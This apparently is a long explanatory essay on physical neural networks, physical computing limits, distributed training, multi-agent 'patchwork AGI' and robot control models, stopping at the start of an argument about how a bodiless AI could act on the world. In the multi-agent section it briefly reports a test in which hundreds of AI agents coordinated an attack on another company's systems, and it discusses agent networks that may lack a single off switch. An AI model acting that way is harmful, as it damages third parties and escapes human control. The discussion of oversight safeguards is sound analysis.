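A physical neural network uses the behaviour of a material to compute weighted sums and apply thresholds. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) surveys networks that use light, springs, liquids in tiny channels and memristors (electronic components with adjustable resistance). In a mechanical network, a spring's stiffness can act as a weight, and a thin beam that suddenly buckles under a large enough load can act as a threshold.

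The simplest approach, called reservoir computing, trains only a program that reads the material's response, not the material itself. Researchers have done this with a bucket of water. They fed in a signal as vibrations, which the water mixed in useful ways, then recorded the ripples and trained a small program to read the answer from them.

To train the material itself, engineers usually train a digital model of it by backpropagation and copy the resulting settings to the device. The more the model differs from the device, the worse this works. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck*, trained a network this way for a memristor chip. It recognised 96.4% of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test, in simulation but only 94.0% on the chip.

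*Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) introduced physics-aware training, which reduces this loss. The real device produces each output, and the digital model only estimates how to change the settings. The estimate only has to point in roughly the right direction, according to *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024). But someone still has to build the model, which is difficult for a large, complicated material.

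The alternative is a local rule, which changes each part of the network according to what happens at that part. Wang and colleagues gave each layer its own goal: to keep information that helps with the answer and discard the rest. Their chip then reached 96.3% accuracy. When one of its signal converters broke, accuracy fell to 73.5%, but retraining the later layers on the faulty signals brought it back above 90%. The chip did not train itself, because a digital computer still calculated the changes.

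### Two resistors that learn

Coupled learning comes closer to a material that trains itself. Stern, Hexner and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in Physical Networks*, proposed it for networks of pipes, springs or resistors. The smallest useful example has two adjustable resistors in a row. One end of the row is at 1 volt and the other at 0, and the output is the voltage at the point between them:

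V = G₁ ÷ (G₁ + G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the resistors' conductances. Suppose both start at 1, so the output is 0.5 volts, and the desired output is 0.8. One round of training goes like this:

1. **Free state.** The trainer applies the input and lets the circuit settle. Each resistor has 0.5 volts across it.
2. **Nudged state.** The trainer holds the output a tenth of the way towards the target, at 0.53 volts. The first resistor now has 0.47 volts across it and the second has 0.53.
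3. **Adjustment.** Each resistor changes its conductance in proportion to the difference between its two squared voltages.

In symbols, the change is

ΔG = (α ÷ 2η) × (V_free² − V_nudged²)

where η is the size of the nudge, here 0.1, and α is the learning rate, here 1. The first resistor's conductance changes by 5 × (0.25 − 0.2209), or about +0.146. The second's changes by 5 × (0.25 − 0.2809), or about −0.155. The output rises to about 0.575 volts, and a second round takes it to 0.63. When it reaches 0.8, the free and nudged states are the same and the changes stop.

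The rule works because a circuit of resistors settles into the voltages that waste the least power, given its inputs. Each adjustment lowers the power wasted in the nudged state relative to the free state, so the circuit settles a little closer to the right answer next time. Each resistor adjusts itself using only its own voltage in each of the two states, without information about the task or the other resistors, whereas backpropagation has to carry an error signal back through the whole network.

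*A Conservation Law for Equilibrium Propagation and Coupled Learning* (McGinnis, Kline and Mori, 2026) proves that the sum of the squared conductances stays constant in circuits like this one if the nudges are very small and the changes gradual. In the example the sum starts at 2, so under those conditions the conductances would end at about 1.37 and 0.34. With larger nudges the sum can drift, and in the example it rises to about 2.04 after two rounds. Real components also work only within a limited range.

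A real circuit can't easily retain its original voltages once its outputs are nudged toward the correct answers. *Physical learning beyond the quasistatic limit* (2021) describes hardware that avoids this problem with two identical networks, one left free and one nudged. Small circuits at each connection compare the two networks and raise or lower the connection's resistance. An ordinary computer still supplies the inputs, reads the outputs and applies the nudge, so the network depends on an outside source of correct answers.

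### From 32 transistors to a trillion weights

A network of ordinary resistors can only add up scaled copies of its inputs, however large it is. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) argues that such linear networks only appear to sort things into classes. Researchers have therefore replaced the resistors with transistors, in which the current is not proportional to the voltage. They adjust each transistor by changing the voltage at its gate, which controls how easily current flows through it.

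The largest such circuits anyone has built are tiny. The one used in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) had 32 self-adjusting connections, and nobody had built a larger one when Pandey, Wu and colleagues simulated much larger circuits in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026). *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks* (2025) simulated plain resistor networks with up to 2,824 connections.

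| Network | Built or simulated | Task | Result | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Built | MNIST digits | 96.3% correct | Memristor array of up to 1,024 by 128 |
| Pandey and colleagues | Simulated | Radar signals, two classes | 97.2% correct | 147 transistors |
| Pandey and colleagues | Simulated | Digits of 8 by 8 pixels | 98.1% correct | 1,247 transistors |
| Pandey and colleagues | Simulated | Writing sentences from 122 words and symbols | 94.8% grammatical | 13,664 transistors |

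The simulated results are encouraging for a local rule, but the tasks are easy. Pandey and colleagues note that linear classifiers get about 96% of the small digits right. Adding realistic noise and differences between transistors reduced their own circuit's score to 96.9%. Their language network saw at most seven words at a time, and a conventional language model had already turned those words into numbers that reflect their meanings. At a more cautious setting, all its sentences were grammatical and 57% were new, but grammatical sentences about quantum mechanics need not be true.

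King, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems as Scalable and Efficient Physical Neural Networks*, simulated networks of connected oscillators. The best reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A more elaborate design reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They think outdated training methods explain part of the performance gap between physical and digital networks, and modern methods raised their scores. They also estimate that a network of 400 oscillators would use between ten and ten thousand times less energy per digit than a digital network. This estimate is rough, and nobody has measured such a device.

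Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 200 million times the number of adjustable values in the largest circuit that Pandey and colleagues simulated. Hardware with programmable weights holds more of them than hardware that trains itself, but still far fewer than Kimi K3. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the largest programmable arrays at about a million weights and whole chips at fewer than 100 million. A trillion weights would take more than 10,000 such chips. Training is another obstacle, since Momeni and colleagues found no method that matched backpropagation at large scale.

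Wright and colleagues propose training a large model on digital computers and then building its weights permanently into a material, such as a block of glass with a finely varying structure. The model could not be reprogrammed afterwards. Light would enter one side, and the pattern that came out would be the answer. Each weight would take up roughly the cube of the light's wavelength. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a cubic centimetre would hold a trillion weights and a cubic metre would hold 10¹⁸.

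The main reason given for building this is to avoid moving data. At one byte per weight, reading 10¹⁸ weights from a separate memory at a trillion bits a second would take about 90 days, while in the glass the weights are already where the light passes. But the light has to interact with itself strongly enough to produce thresholds, and engineers would have to make the structure precisely throughout the block. Nobody has built one at anything like this scale. In a related digital product, the company Taalas has wired a language model with 8 billion weights permanently into a chip, which reportedly runs the model about ten times as fast as a conventional AI chip does and uses a tenth of the power.

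A fixed block would also lose some of the advantages of software. Its owner could not edit the weights to correct a bad answer, and would have to add a programmable computer to adjust the block's inputs or outputs. The block could run an existing model quickly, but the model would have to come from elsewhere.

### Programmable matter and computronium

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described programmable matter, a dense array of simple computing elements that each interact only with their neighbours. Such an array could model almost any physical object, much as a grid of cells can model flowing water if each cell repeatedly updates its own pressure and speed. They called a hypothetical material of this kind "computronium". Writers have since used the word for the best possible arrangement of matter for computing.

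Engineers now also use "programmable matter" for materials whose shape or stiffness they can change on command. *In Situ Local Learning of Dynamic Network Materials* (Li and Mao, 2026) connects these materials with physical neural networks. In its method, a force shakes a network of masses and springs. The trainer records the difference between the output and the desired movement, then plays this error backwards in time into the same network. Each spring's adjustment depends only on how that spring stretched in the two runs. The same method can train a network to classify vowels or to hide an obstacle from passing waves.

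de Kergariou, le Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Engineering Material Neural Networks*, propose extending such ideas to materials that carry loads, so that a structure could learn to respond to its surroundings. Their proposal concerns useful structures, and an aircraft wing that adapts to gusts does not need to read a contract.

Physics limits how much any computronium could do. The limit comes from a theorem that Margolus later proved with Lev Levitin. A system needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, and the more energy it has, the shorter this time is. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, states the result as a maximum number of operations per second:

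operations per second ≤ 2E ÷ πħ

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, applied this in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. If all its mass served as energy for computing, E would be mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit would be

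2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (3.14 × 1.0545 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

An AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. Each FLOP involves many elementary operations, so this figure is not directly comparable to the limit, but the limit is clearly too high to constrain any foreseeable machine.

Lloyd's laptop is also far from being a design. Almost all the energy of ordinary matter is in the mass of its particles, and releasing it would destroy the computer's structure. From outside, the laptop would look like a gas at about a billion degrees, "a small piece of the Big Bang", and nobody knows how to contain that, let alone program it. It would also have to correct errors, and by Landauer's principle, erasing them produces heat.

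The time signals take to travel would limit even this laptop. Each of its roughly 10³¹ bits could change 10¹⁹ times a second, but light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres. A bit could therefore change about three billion times before a signal from the far side arrived. The laptop would have to do most of its work in parallel, with each region relying on nearby information.

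*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the true limits are about a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for calculations done one step at a time. For a more realistic computer that stores information in atomic nuclei, it gives a limit of about 10³⁹ operations a second.

Operations in this sense are changes of physical state, and they need not compute anything useful. On Lloyd's account, all physical systems register and process information, including rocks. But a rock lacks an organisation that turns those changes into answers, and Lloyd's limit does not help anyone find one.

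### What distance costs

Chips at different sites can already run one program together, but no signal between them can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so two computers 300 kilometres apart can exchange a signal about as quickly as the two sides of a brain can.

Relative to the speed of the parts, however, the delay is far worse. A busy neuron fires about once every ten milliseconds, so the time a signal takes to cross the brain barely holds it up. A one-gigahertz processor completes a million cycles in one millisecond. A machine that thought at human speed could span a small country and have the same delays as a brain. If it thought a thousand times as fast, it would have to fit within about 300 metres to keep its delays in the same proportion.

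The effect of the delay depends on where engineers divide the work. Suppose a 60-layer language model is split evenly between two cities 200 kilometres apart and writes an answer of 500 fragments. If successive layers alternate between the cities, the signal makes about 30,000 crossings, which add about 30 seconds. If the first 30 layers are in one city and the last 30 in the other, each fragment needs only two crossings, and the delay adds about one second. At 10,000 kilometres, the first arrangement would add about 25 minutes and the second about 50 seconds.

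A system spread around the world therefore works best if its parts can do a lot of work on their own between messages. This suits many tasks, such as checking a thousand documents or testing a thousand designs, but a long chain of reasoning would run faster in one building.

### Training across distant sites

Training needs far more communication than answering questions. In the usual method, all the chips average their proposed changes to the model's weights after every step. If several sites train a model with 10 billion weights, and each site has to send two bytes per weight over a connection of one gigabit a second, sending the changes takes 160 seconds. If the training step itself takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94% of the time.

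The remedy is to communicate less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo in 2023, which works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites send one another the total change in each weight and average these totals.
4. Every site applies the average, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and starts again.

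With 500 steps between messages, the sites in the example would compute for 5,000 seconds and communicate for 160, so they would be idle about 3% of the time. The copies become different between messages, but in the original experiments with eight groups of chips, the result was as good as with constant communication.

Later projects used variants of this method over the ordinary internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, followed in 2026, and its developers describe its training as the largest collaborative run of this kind. Participants could join or leave during the run, which used about 1.1 trillion fragments of text.

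Training takes roughly six FLOPs per weight for each fragment, so Covenant-72B needed about

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, about 80 times as much. Training on volunteers' machines works, but it has not reached the scale of training in single large installations. AI companies can also link their own data centres with dedicated fibre. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres.

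Wang and colleagues tried something similar with physical hardware, using scattered light in Paris for one part of their network and memristors in Beijing for another. Each part had its own training objective, so the two could train at the same time without constantly exchanging messages.

Each of these projects trains a single model in several places. After training, anyone with enough chips can run the whole model in one room. A group of separate models that work together is distributed in a stronger sense, because no single model needs to have all the group's abilities.

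### General intelligence from many agents

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI might first appear in a group of AI agents, which are programs that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, to complete a task. In what they call "patchwork AGI", no single agent would be generally intelligent, but together the agents would have enough complementary skills to do what an AGI could do.

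Suppose a customer wants to know whether to open a shop in another country. One agent divides the question into tasks. Other agents look up rents, translate the local regulations, estimate sales and check the arithmetic, and the first agent combines their reports. If the first agent could also find and hire new specialists for unfamiliar problems, the group would be able to handle a growing range of questions. Cost could encourage this arrangement, because a small specialised model is often cheaper to run than a large general one.

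Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a related model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a wide range of services, each with a limited task, including services that design new services. Together they could do everything people want done. Drexler concluded that society could have the benefits of very advanced AI without building one unified agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

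Tomašev and colleagues worry that general ability could emerge from a network of agents without anyone planning it, and that safety tests of individual agents would miss it. Such a network might also have no single off switch. They propose running agents in controlled markets, with transaction records, reputations for the agents and human oversight. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reported that hundreds of AI agents coordinated an attack on another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

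Language models have developed only partly as Drexler expected. Companies do sell AI as services, but many of these services run on the same general model, which can both translate a regulation and check the arithmetic. Copies of one model assigned to different jobs are less varied than their roles suggest, and they are likely to share the same blind spots.

Groups also make mistakes of their own. If a task passes through 20 agents in turn and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, everything goes right in only

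0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of cases. Agents that check one another's work can improve on this, but checking costs time and helps less when the checker makes the same errors as the worker. Against this, a group can divide up a job that is too large for one agent to keep track of, as people do in companies.

Researchers could test whether a group has abilities its members lack by giving the best single member the same tools and as much computing as the whole group, then comparing the results. If the single agent did just as well, the group would only be a way of running it faster. If the group succeeded at many kinds of work that no member could do even with plenty of time, it would be fair to attribute the general intelligence to the group.

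### When a collection counts as one mind

A company can design an aircraft that none of its employees could design alone, yet few people think the company itself has a mind. Task-based definitions of AGI do not require a mind, so a patchwork of agents could meet them while being as divided as a company.

Michael Levin, the biologist who helped create xenobots, thinks that divided systems and single minds differ only in degree, since every animal's body is a collection of cells. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he proposed measuring any agent by how far its largest goals extend in space and time, a range he calls its "cognitive light cone". A bacterium acts on the sugar around it over the next few minutes. A dog can care about its territory and this evening's meal, while a person can work to help strangers who will live a century from now.

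Levin's main evidence comes from how bodies take shape. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a fragment. After a brief treatment that disrupts the electrical signals between their cells, some fragments grow a head at each end. If researchers later cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces can grow two heads again, although their genes have not changed. Levin concludes that the cells share an electrical memory of the body they are meant to build, and that this goal belongs to the group because no single cell has a representation of a head.

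Levin attributes this unity to how the cells are connected. Small channels called gap junctions let signals pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. These signals carry no mark of where they came from, so a cell can't easily separate its neighbour's information from its own. He sees cancer as the reverse process, in which cells lose contact with the group and go back to the goals of a single cell. When his laboratory gave tadpole cells a tumour-causing gene and then changed the cells' electrical state, fewer tumours formed.

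Critics object to the vocabulary more than to the experiments. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in *Cognition Wars* (2018) that simple organisms process information without having cognition, because they lack concepts and thoughts. Words like "goal" and "memory" may add little to a chemical and electrical account of the worms. A network of cells with two stable electrical patterns would stay in whichever one it was pushed into, like a light switch. Levin replies that it is right to describe a system as having goals if this helps researchers predict and change what it does. His laboratory found the two-headed worms by looking for a stored pattern.

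That is a good reason to use such language in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the worm's cells form a mind that thinks or feels. Levin accepts that, by the same standard, a thermostat has a small goal. Companies and governments also have very large light cones under his measure, so anyone who doubts that a government is a mind can't use it to decide whether a group of AI agents is one.

His point about connections is more useful here. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the halves of the brain. Afterwards, patients mostly behave like one person in daily life, but in some experiments one hand responds to a picture that the patient says they did not see. Scientists still disagree about whether these patients have one mind or two, but the cases suggest that a mind's unity depends at least partly on how much information its parts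 can exchange.

AI agents usually exchange written messages, which leave out most of what went on inside the sender, so in this respect they are more like colleagues than like cells joined by gap junctions. Engineers could connect them more closely by letting them share one memory or pass their internal numbers directly. The more closely agents were connected, the less sense it would make to ask what any one of them knew or wanted. Distance would make such close connections harder, because agents on different continents would wait a tenth of a second or more for each reply.

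## Robots as bodies for AI

AI agents on different continents can wait a tenth of a second for each other's messages, but a robot that is losing its grip on a glass often can't wait that long. Even if intelligence doesn't need a body, a program that cannot move anything depends on people for every physical job. Robots could remove that dependence if they worked well enough and there were enough of them.

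### From camera pictures to motor commands

Most leading robot control models are vision-language-action models. They take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and output commands for the robot's motors. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, usually operated remotely by a person.

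Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this kind from the American company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion weights. Some 4 billion come from Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements. While the robot works, the system repeats these steps:

1. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds, along with the positions of the robot's joints.
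2. A second model breaks the task into steps, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also draw what the scene should look like after the step.
3. The action expert produces the next 50 commands in one go. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, they cover one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, then switches to a new batch based on newer pictures.

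Working in batches lets the robot keep moving while the model computes. Ai and colleagues trained the model to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded movements more probable:

maximise the average of log p(a | o, c)

Here a is a batch of recorded commands, o is the camera and joint readings, and c is the instruction. The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in five small steps. If a command starts at 0.9 and the movement it is heading for needs 0.4, each step might subtract 0.1. Suppose half the operators reached round a glass on the left and half on the right. A simpler method that predicted the average of their movements would send the robot straight into the glass. Different random starts may lead the action expert to different routes, but the result should rarely land in between.

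The instruction can also include a desired speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, because people have labelled the recordings with both. This lets the model learn from clumsy attempts but avoid copying them when asked for a 5. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model with labels but could make a model without them worse.

### What carries over from the web

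Training on web data helps a robot learn what things are called, what they look like and what they are for. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors when Ai and colleagues asked it to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup". It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training recordings only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. That success depended on the image generator, which had learned from pictures and videos on the web.

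Knowing what an appliance is for does not tell a robot how to move to use it. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot trying to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only the instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and after further training on those spoken instructions it no longer needed the person. The company then searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, so the task was not entirely new. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much training data it is hard to say which tasks are new to a model.

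Movement skills can carry over from one robot to another. The AI model π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its laundry recordings came from smaller arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, against 80.6% for ten experienced operators who controlled the heavy arms remotely and were also new to folding shirts with them. But a person folding a shirt by hand would be faster and would rarely fail.

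General AI agents can also control robots without any robot demonstrations, at least in simulation. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that such agents achieved 99.0% success on CaP-Bench, a set of seven tasks such as stacking and wiping. Programs written by human experts averaged 82.6% on the same tasks. On a second test, LIBERO-PRO, the agents reached 87.0%.

### Unfamiliar objects and homes

Success rates fall when the surroundings change. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compared several models on real robots across four tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested how Google's Gemma 4 model directed a robot and household devices in a simulated house, and then in ten other homes.

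| Model | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, real robot | 48% | 5% (new objects) |
| π0, real robot | 72% | about 58% (new objects) |
| π0.7, real robots | often above 90% | 60–80% (new tasks, or new pairings of task and robot) |
| Gemma 4, simulated homes | 60% | 42% (new homes) |

The rows come from different tests, so only the drop within each row is informative. Some of Gemma's failures were also worse than leaving a chore undone. In seven of the eight additional homes that included the task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

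Trials in real homes are still small. *π0.5* (2025) reports that an earlier Physical Intelligence model consistently succeeded at various cleaning tasks in three homes that were not in its training data. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms.

Google DeepMind's results vary widely from task to task. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a July 2026 demonstration of the company's Gemini Robotics 2 model in which a humanoid robot, given one instruction, walked to a table, picked up a watering can and placed it in a bin on a low shelf. The demonstration shows only that the robot completed the task at least once. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives success rates measured by the company. An Apollo humanoid succeeded 68.4% of the time when picking objects up from a table and 45.7% when picking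 them up from the floor. With a more dexterous hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time.

Most of these tasks last seconds or minutes. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, but its π0.7 model still needed coaching for new kitchen tasks of up to five minutes.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but struggled to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Like Brooks, he attributed this to the long evolution of seeing and moving, which is also why they feel effortless to us.

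*CAPEX* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the controller of a simulated kitchen robot. Without help, the model placed a mug under a coffee machine in 3 of 20 attempts of up to 30 seconds each. It moved an object from a counter to a cabinet in 2 of 20, and from a drawer to a counter in none. The starting positions came from human demonstrations, so people could do these tasks with the same robot. The model does well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so its abilities are uneven in much the way Moravec described.

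They also improved quickly. When the model could draw on experience from the tasks, it succeeded in 6, 12 and 13 of 20 attempts. The near-perfect scores in *OpenRUA* likewise show that some physical tasks are now easy for AI, at least on a simulated table.

People find screwing in a light bulb about as easy as removing it, but the robot's success rates on the two tasks differed by 56 percentage points. Removing a bulb mostly requires turning it, while inserting one requires lining up two threads, which people do largely by feel. This suggests a narrower version of the paradox, in which the hard part of physical work may be contact that a camera can't see well, rather than movement in general.

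A lack of data could also explain the paradox, since the web contains far more records of human reasoning than of movement. If that is the main cause, the paradox should weaken as robots gather more experience.

### The shortage of robot data

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained a model on 14,618 hours of robot recordings, about as long as a child has been awake by age three and a half. At 50 commands a second, that would be about 2.6 billion commands. Covenant-72B, the language model trained on volunteers' machines, was trained on about 400 times as many fragments of text. A command is not equivalent to a fragment of text, since it contains several numbers. But successive commands are often nearly identical, so a robot learns little from most of them.

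The model succeeded in only 11.5% of attempts at simulated tasks it had not been specifically trained on. Adding up to 45,938 hours of first-person video raised this to 13.9%. Video is plentiful, but it doesn't record how much force people apply with their hands.

The variety of a robot's training data may matter more than the volume. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) argues that a robot can place an unfamiliar kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen only if its data come from many different settings. Ai and colleagues found some support for this. Removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth.

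Simulation can supply some of the missing practice. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), trial and error in one simulator raised a general model's success rate on 120 tasks in a second simulator from 5.4% to 37.3%. The best of four specialised robot models did about as well, while π0.5 scored 28.0% and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 scored 7.2%.

Robots in regular use would produce far more data. Ten thousand robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would record 20 million hours annually, over a thousand times the robot data used in *Open-HumanWAM*. But if they all sorted the same parts, most of those hours would be of very little use for training a model.

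### Hands, batteries and mistakes

Many robots still have two-fingered grippers, but the hand on the newest Apollo has five fingers and can move in 22 independent ways, close to the number for a human hand. Touch lags further behind. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, whereas π0.7 receives no touch signals and estimates its grip from images and joint positions. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, partly on 5,000 hours of touch data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

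Batteries limit how long a robot can work away from a socket. Makers of humanoid robots typically advertise two to five hours of work per charge. A robot that draws 500 watts on average would empty a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in four hours. Swapping batteries solves this problem in a factory, but is harder to do on a remote building site.

In Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apollo robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted loose parts into trays with a success rate of 96%, according to Google. At that rate, a robot doing one such job a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. With a 99.9% success rate, it would fail about once every two shifts. Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, said developers have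 to trade accuracy on particular jobs against the range of jobs a robot can do.

Robots also remain slow. Google says that version 2.5 works 20–30% faster than the previous version, but that only compares one robot with another. General models are slower still. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in about 83% of simulated episodes but took a median of 6.4 minutes per episode. About 80% of that time was spent waiting for the model, so an episode would take about 77 seconds if the model responded instantly.

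### How many humanoid robots exist

Two market research firms have counted the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. The firms disagree more about individual makers, with IDC attributing about 5,000 robots to the Chinese company Unitree and Counterpoint more than 7,000.

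Customers in China received over 19,000 of the robots in IDC's count, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* reports that much of that demand came from "robot schools" that the Chinese government set up to train AI systems, and that the average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600.

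A shipped humanoid robot may not be doing useful work. Counterpoint expects service and industrial jobs to overtake entertainment, research and data collection as uses for humanoids only over the next five years. Humanoids are a tiny fraction of all robots, since factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, mostly arms fixed in place.

Forecasts and company plans are much larger. IDC expects shipments of 750,000 humanoids in 2030. Tesla has announced a production line meant to make a million of its Optimus robots a year, but the company is not on IDC's list of the ten largest suppliers.

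### The argument for an industrial explosion

Robots could multiply much faster if they built one another. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that advanced AI could start such a process. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI that can do most intellectual work first directs human workers, who are already numerous and have capable hands. Output rises because they get expert instructions at every step.
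2. Some of that output goes into robots, until robots can do all the physical work of mining, building and manufacturing, including making more robots.
3. The number of workers then no longer depends on the human population. Each generation of robots and factories helps to build a larger one.
4. Growth continues until something else runs short, such as energy or materials.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill add a last phase in which machines manufacture with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

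How soon this would change the world depends on the doubling time, D. Growing from N₀ robots to N takes

time = D × log₂(N ÷ N₀).

From 100,000 robots to one billion is a factor of 10,000, and log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3.

| Doubling time | Time from 100,000 to one billion |
|---|---|
| One week | 3 months |
| Six months | 6.6 years |
| One year | 13 years |
| Two years | 27 years |
| Five years | 66 years |

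By IDC's count, humanoid shipments recently doubled about every five months, but they started from a tiny base and existing factories supplied the parts. IDC's forecast for 2030 implies that shipments will double roughly once a year from about 50,000 in 2026. People would still do much of the work of making the robots at either rate, so neither rate measures how fast robots could build more robots.

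Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed from data on American industry and concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The method uses tables that list what each industry buys from the others, and asks how fast they could all grow if labour were free. A simplified version shows what matters. If a dollar's worth of machines and buildings produces 80 cents' worth of new ones a year, and 10 cents' worth wears out, the stock grows at a rate of 70% and doubles in

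0.69 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1 year.

If it produces only 40 cents' worth, the doubling time is 2.3 years, and reaching a billion robots takes 31 years instead of 13.

Free labour is a strong assumption. If robots could do 95% of the work and people still had to do the rest, output could rise at most twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before there were too few workers. Existing robots can do far less than 95% of the work, and the remaining jobs would probably be the hardest to automate.

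A more familiar objection is that raw materials would run short. A billion robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3% of the steel the world makes in a year. Scarcer materials are a bigger problem. If each robot needed 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, a billion would use about 12 years of world production at roughly 250,000 tonnes a year. Binder replies in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* that scarcity of raw materials is not a hard barrier. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, and robots could dig new mines. But opening a mine takes time, and a delay of several years matters a great deal if the expected doubling time is one year.

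A billion robots running at 500 watts each would draw 500 gigawatts, about a seventh of the world's average electricity generation. The mines, smelters and factories that make them would need much more energy, and would have to grow as fast as the number of robots.

Factories take time to build too. If a robot factory takes two years to build, the industry can double every year only if each factory's output is enough to set up three more during those two years. The robots also need chips, and a new chip plant takes years to build and relies on machines from a single company. Binder expects a fast-growing economy to use cheap, disposable infrastructure, since a building that will soon be obsolete need not last 50 years. This works better for warehouses than for chip plants, which need extreme precision from the first day.

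One commenter on *The industrial explosion* proposes growing biological workers to avoid worldwide supply chains. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, so engineered creatures might multiply at that rate, merge into larger "biorobots" and build ordinary factories. But flies grow that fast by eating sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, and xenobots made from frog cells are still less than a millimetre wide.

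## How an AI without a body can act on the physical world

An AI system doesn't have to wait for a billion robots before it can move things. The opposite view, that a system without a body is confined to screens, rests on a simple argument:

1. A program in a data centre can only produce signals, such as text, speech or code.
2. Changing the physical world means moving matter.
3. Therefore the program cannot change the physical world until somebody gives it a body.

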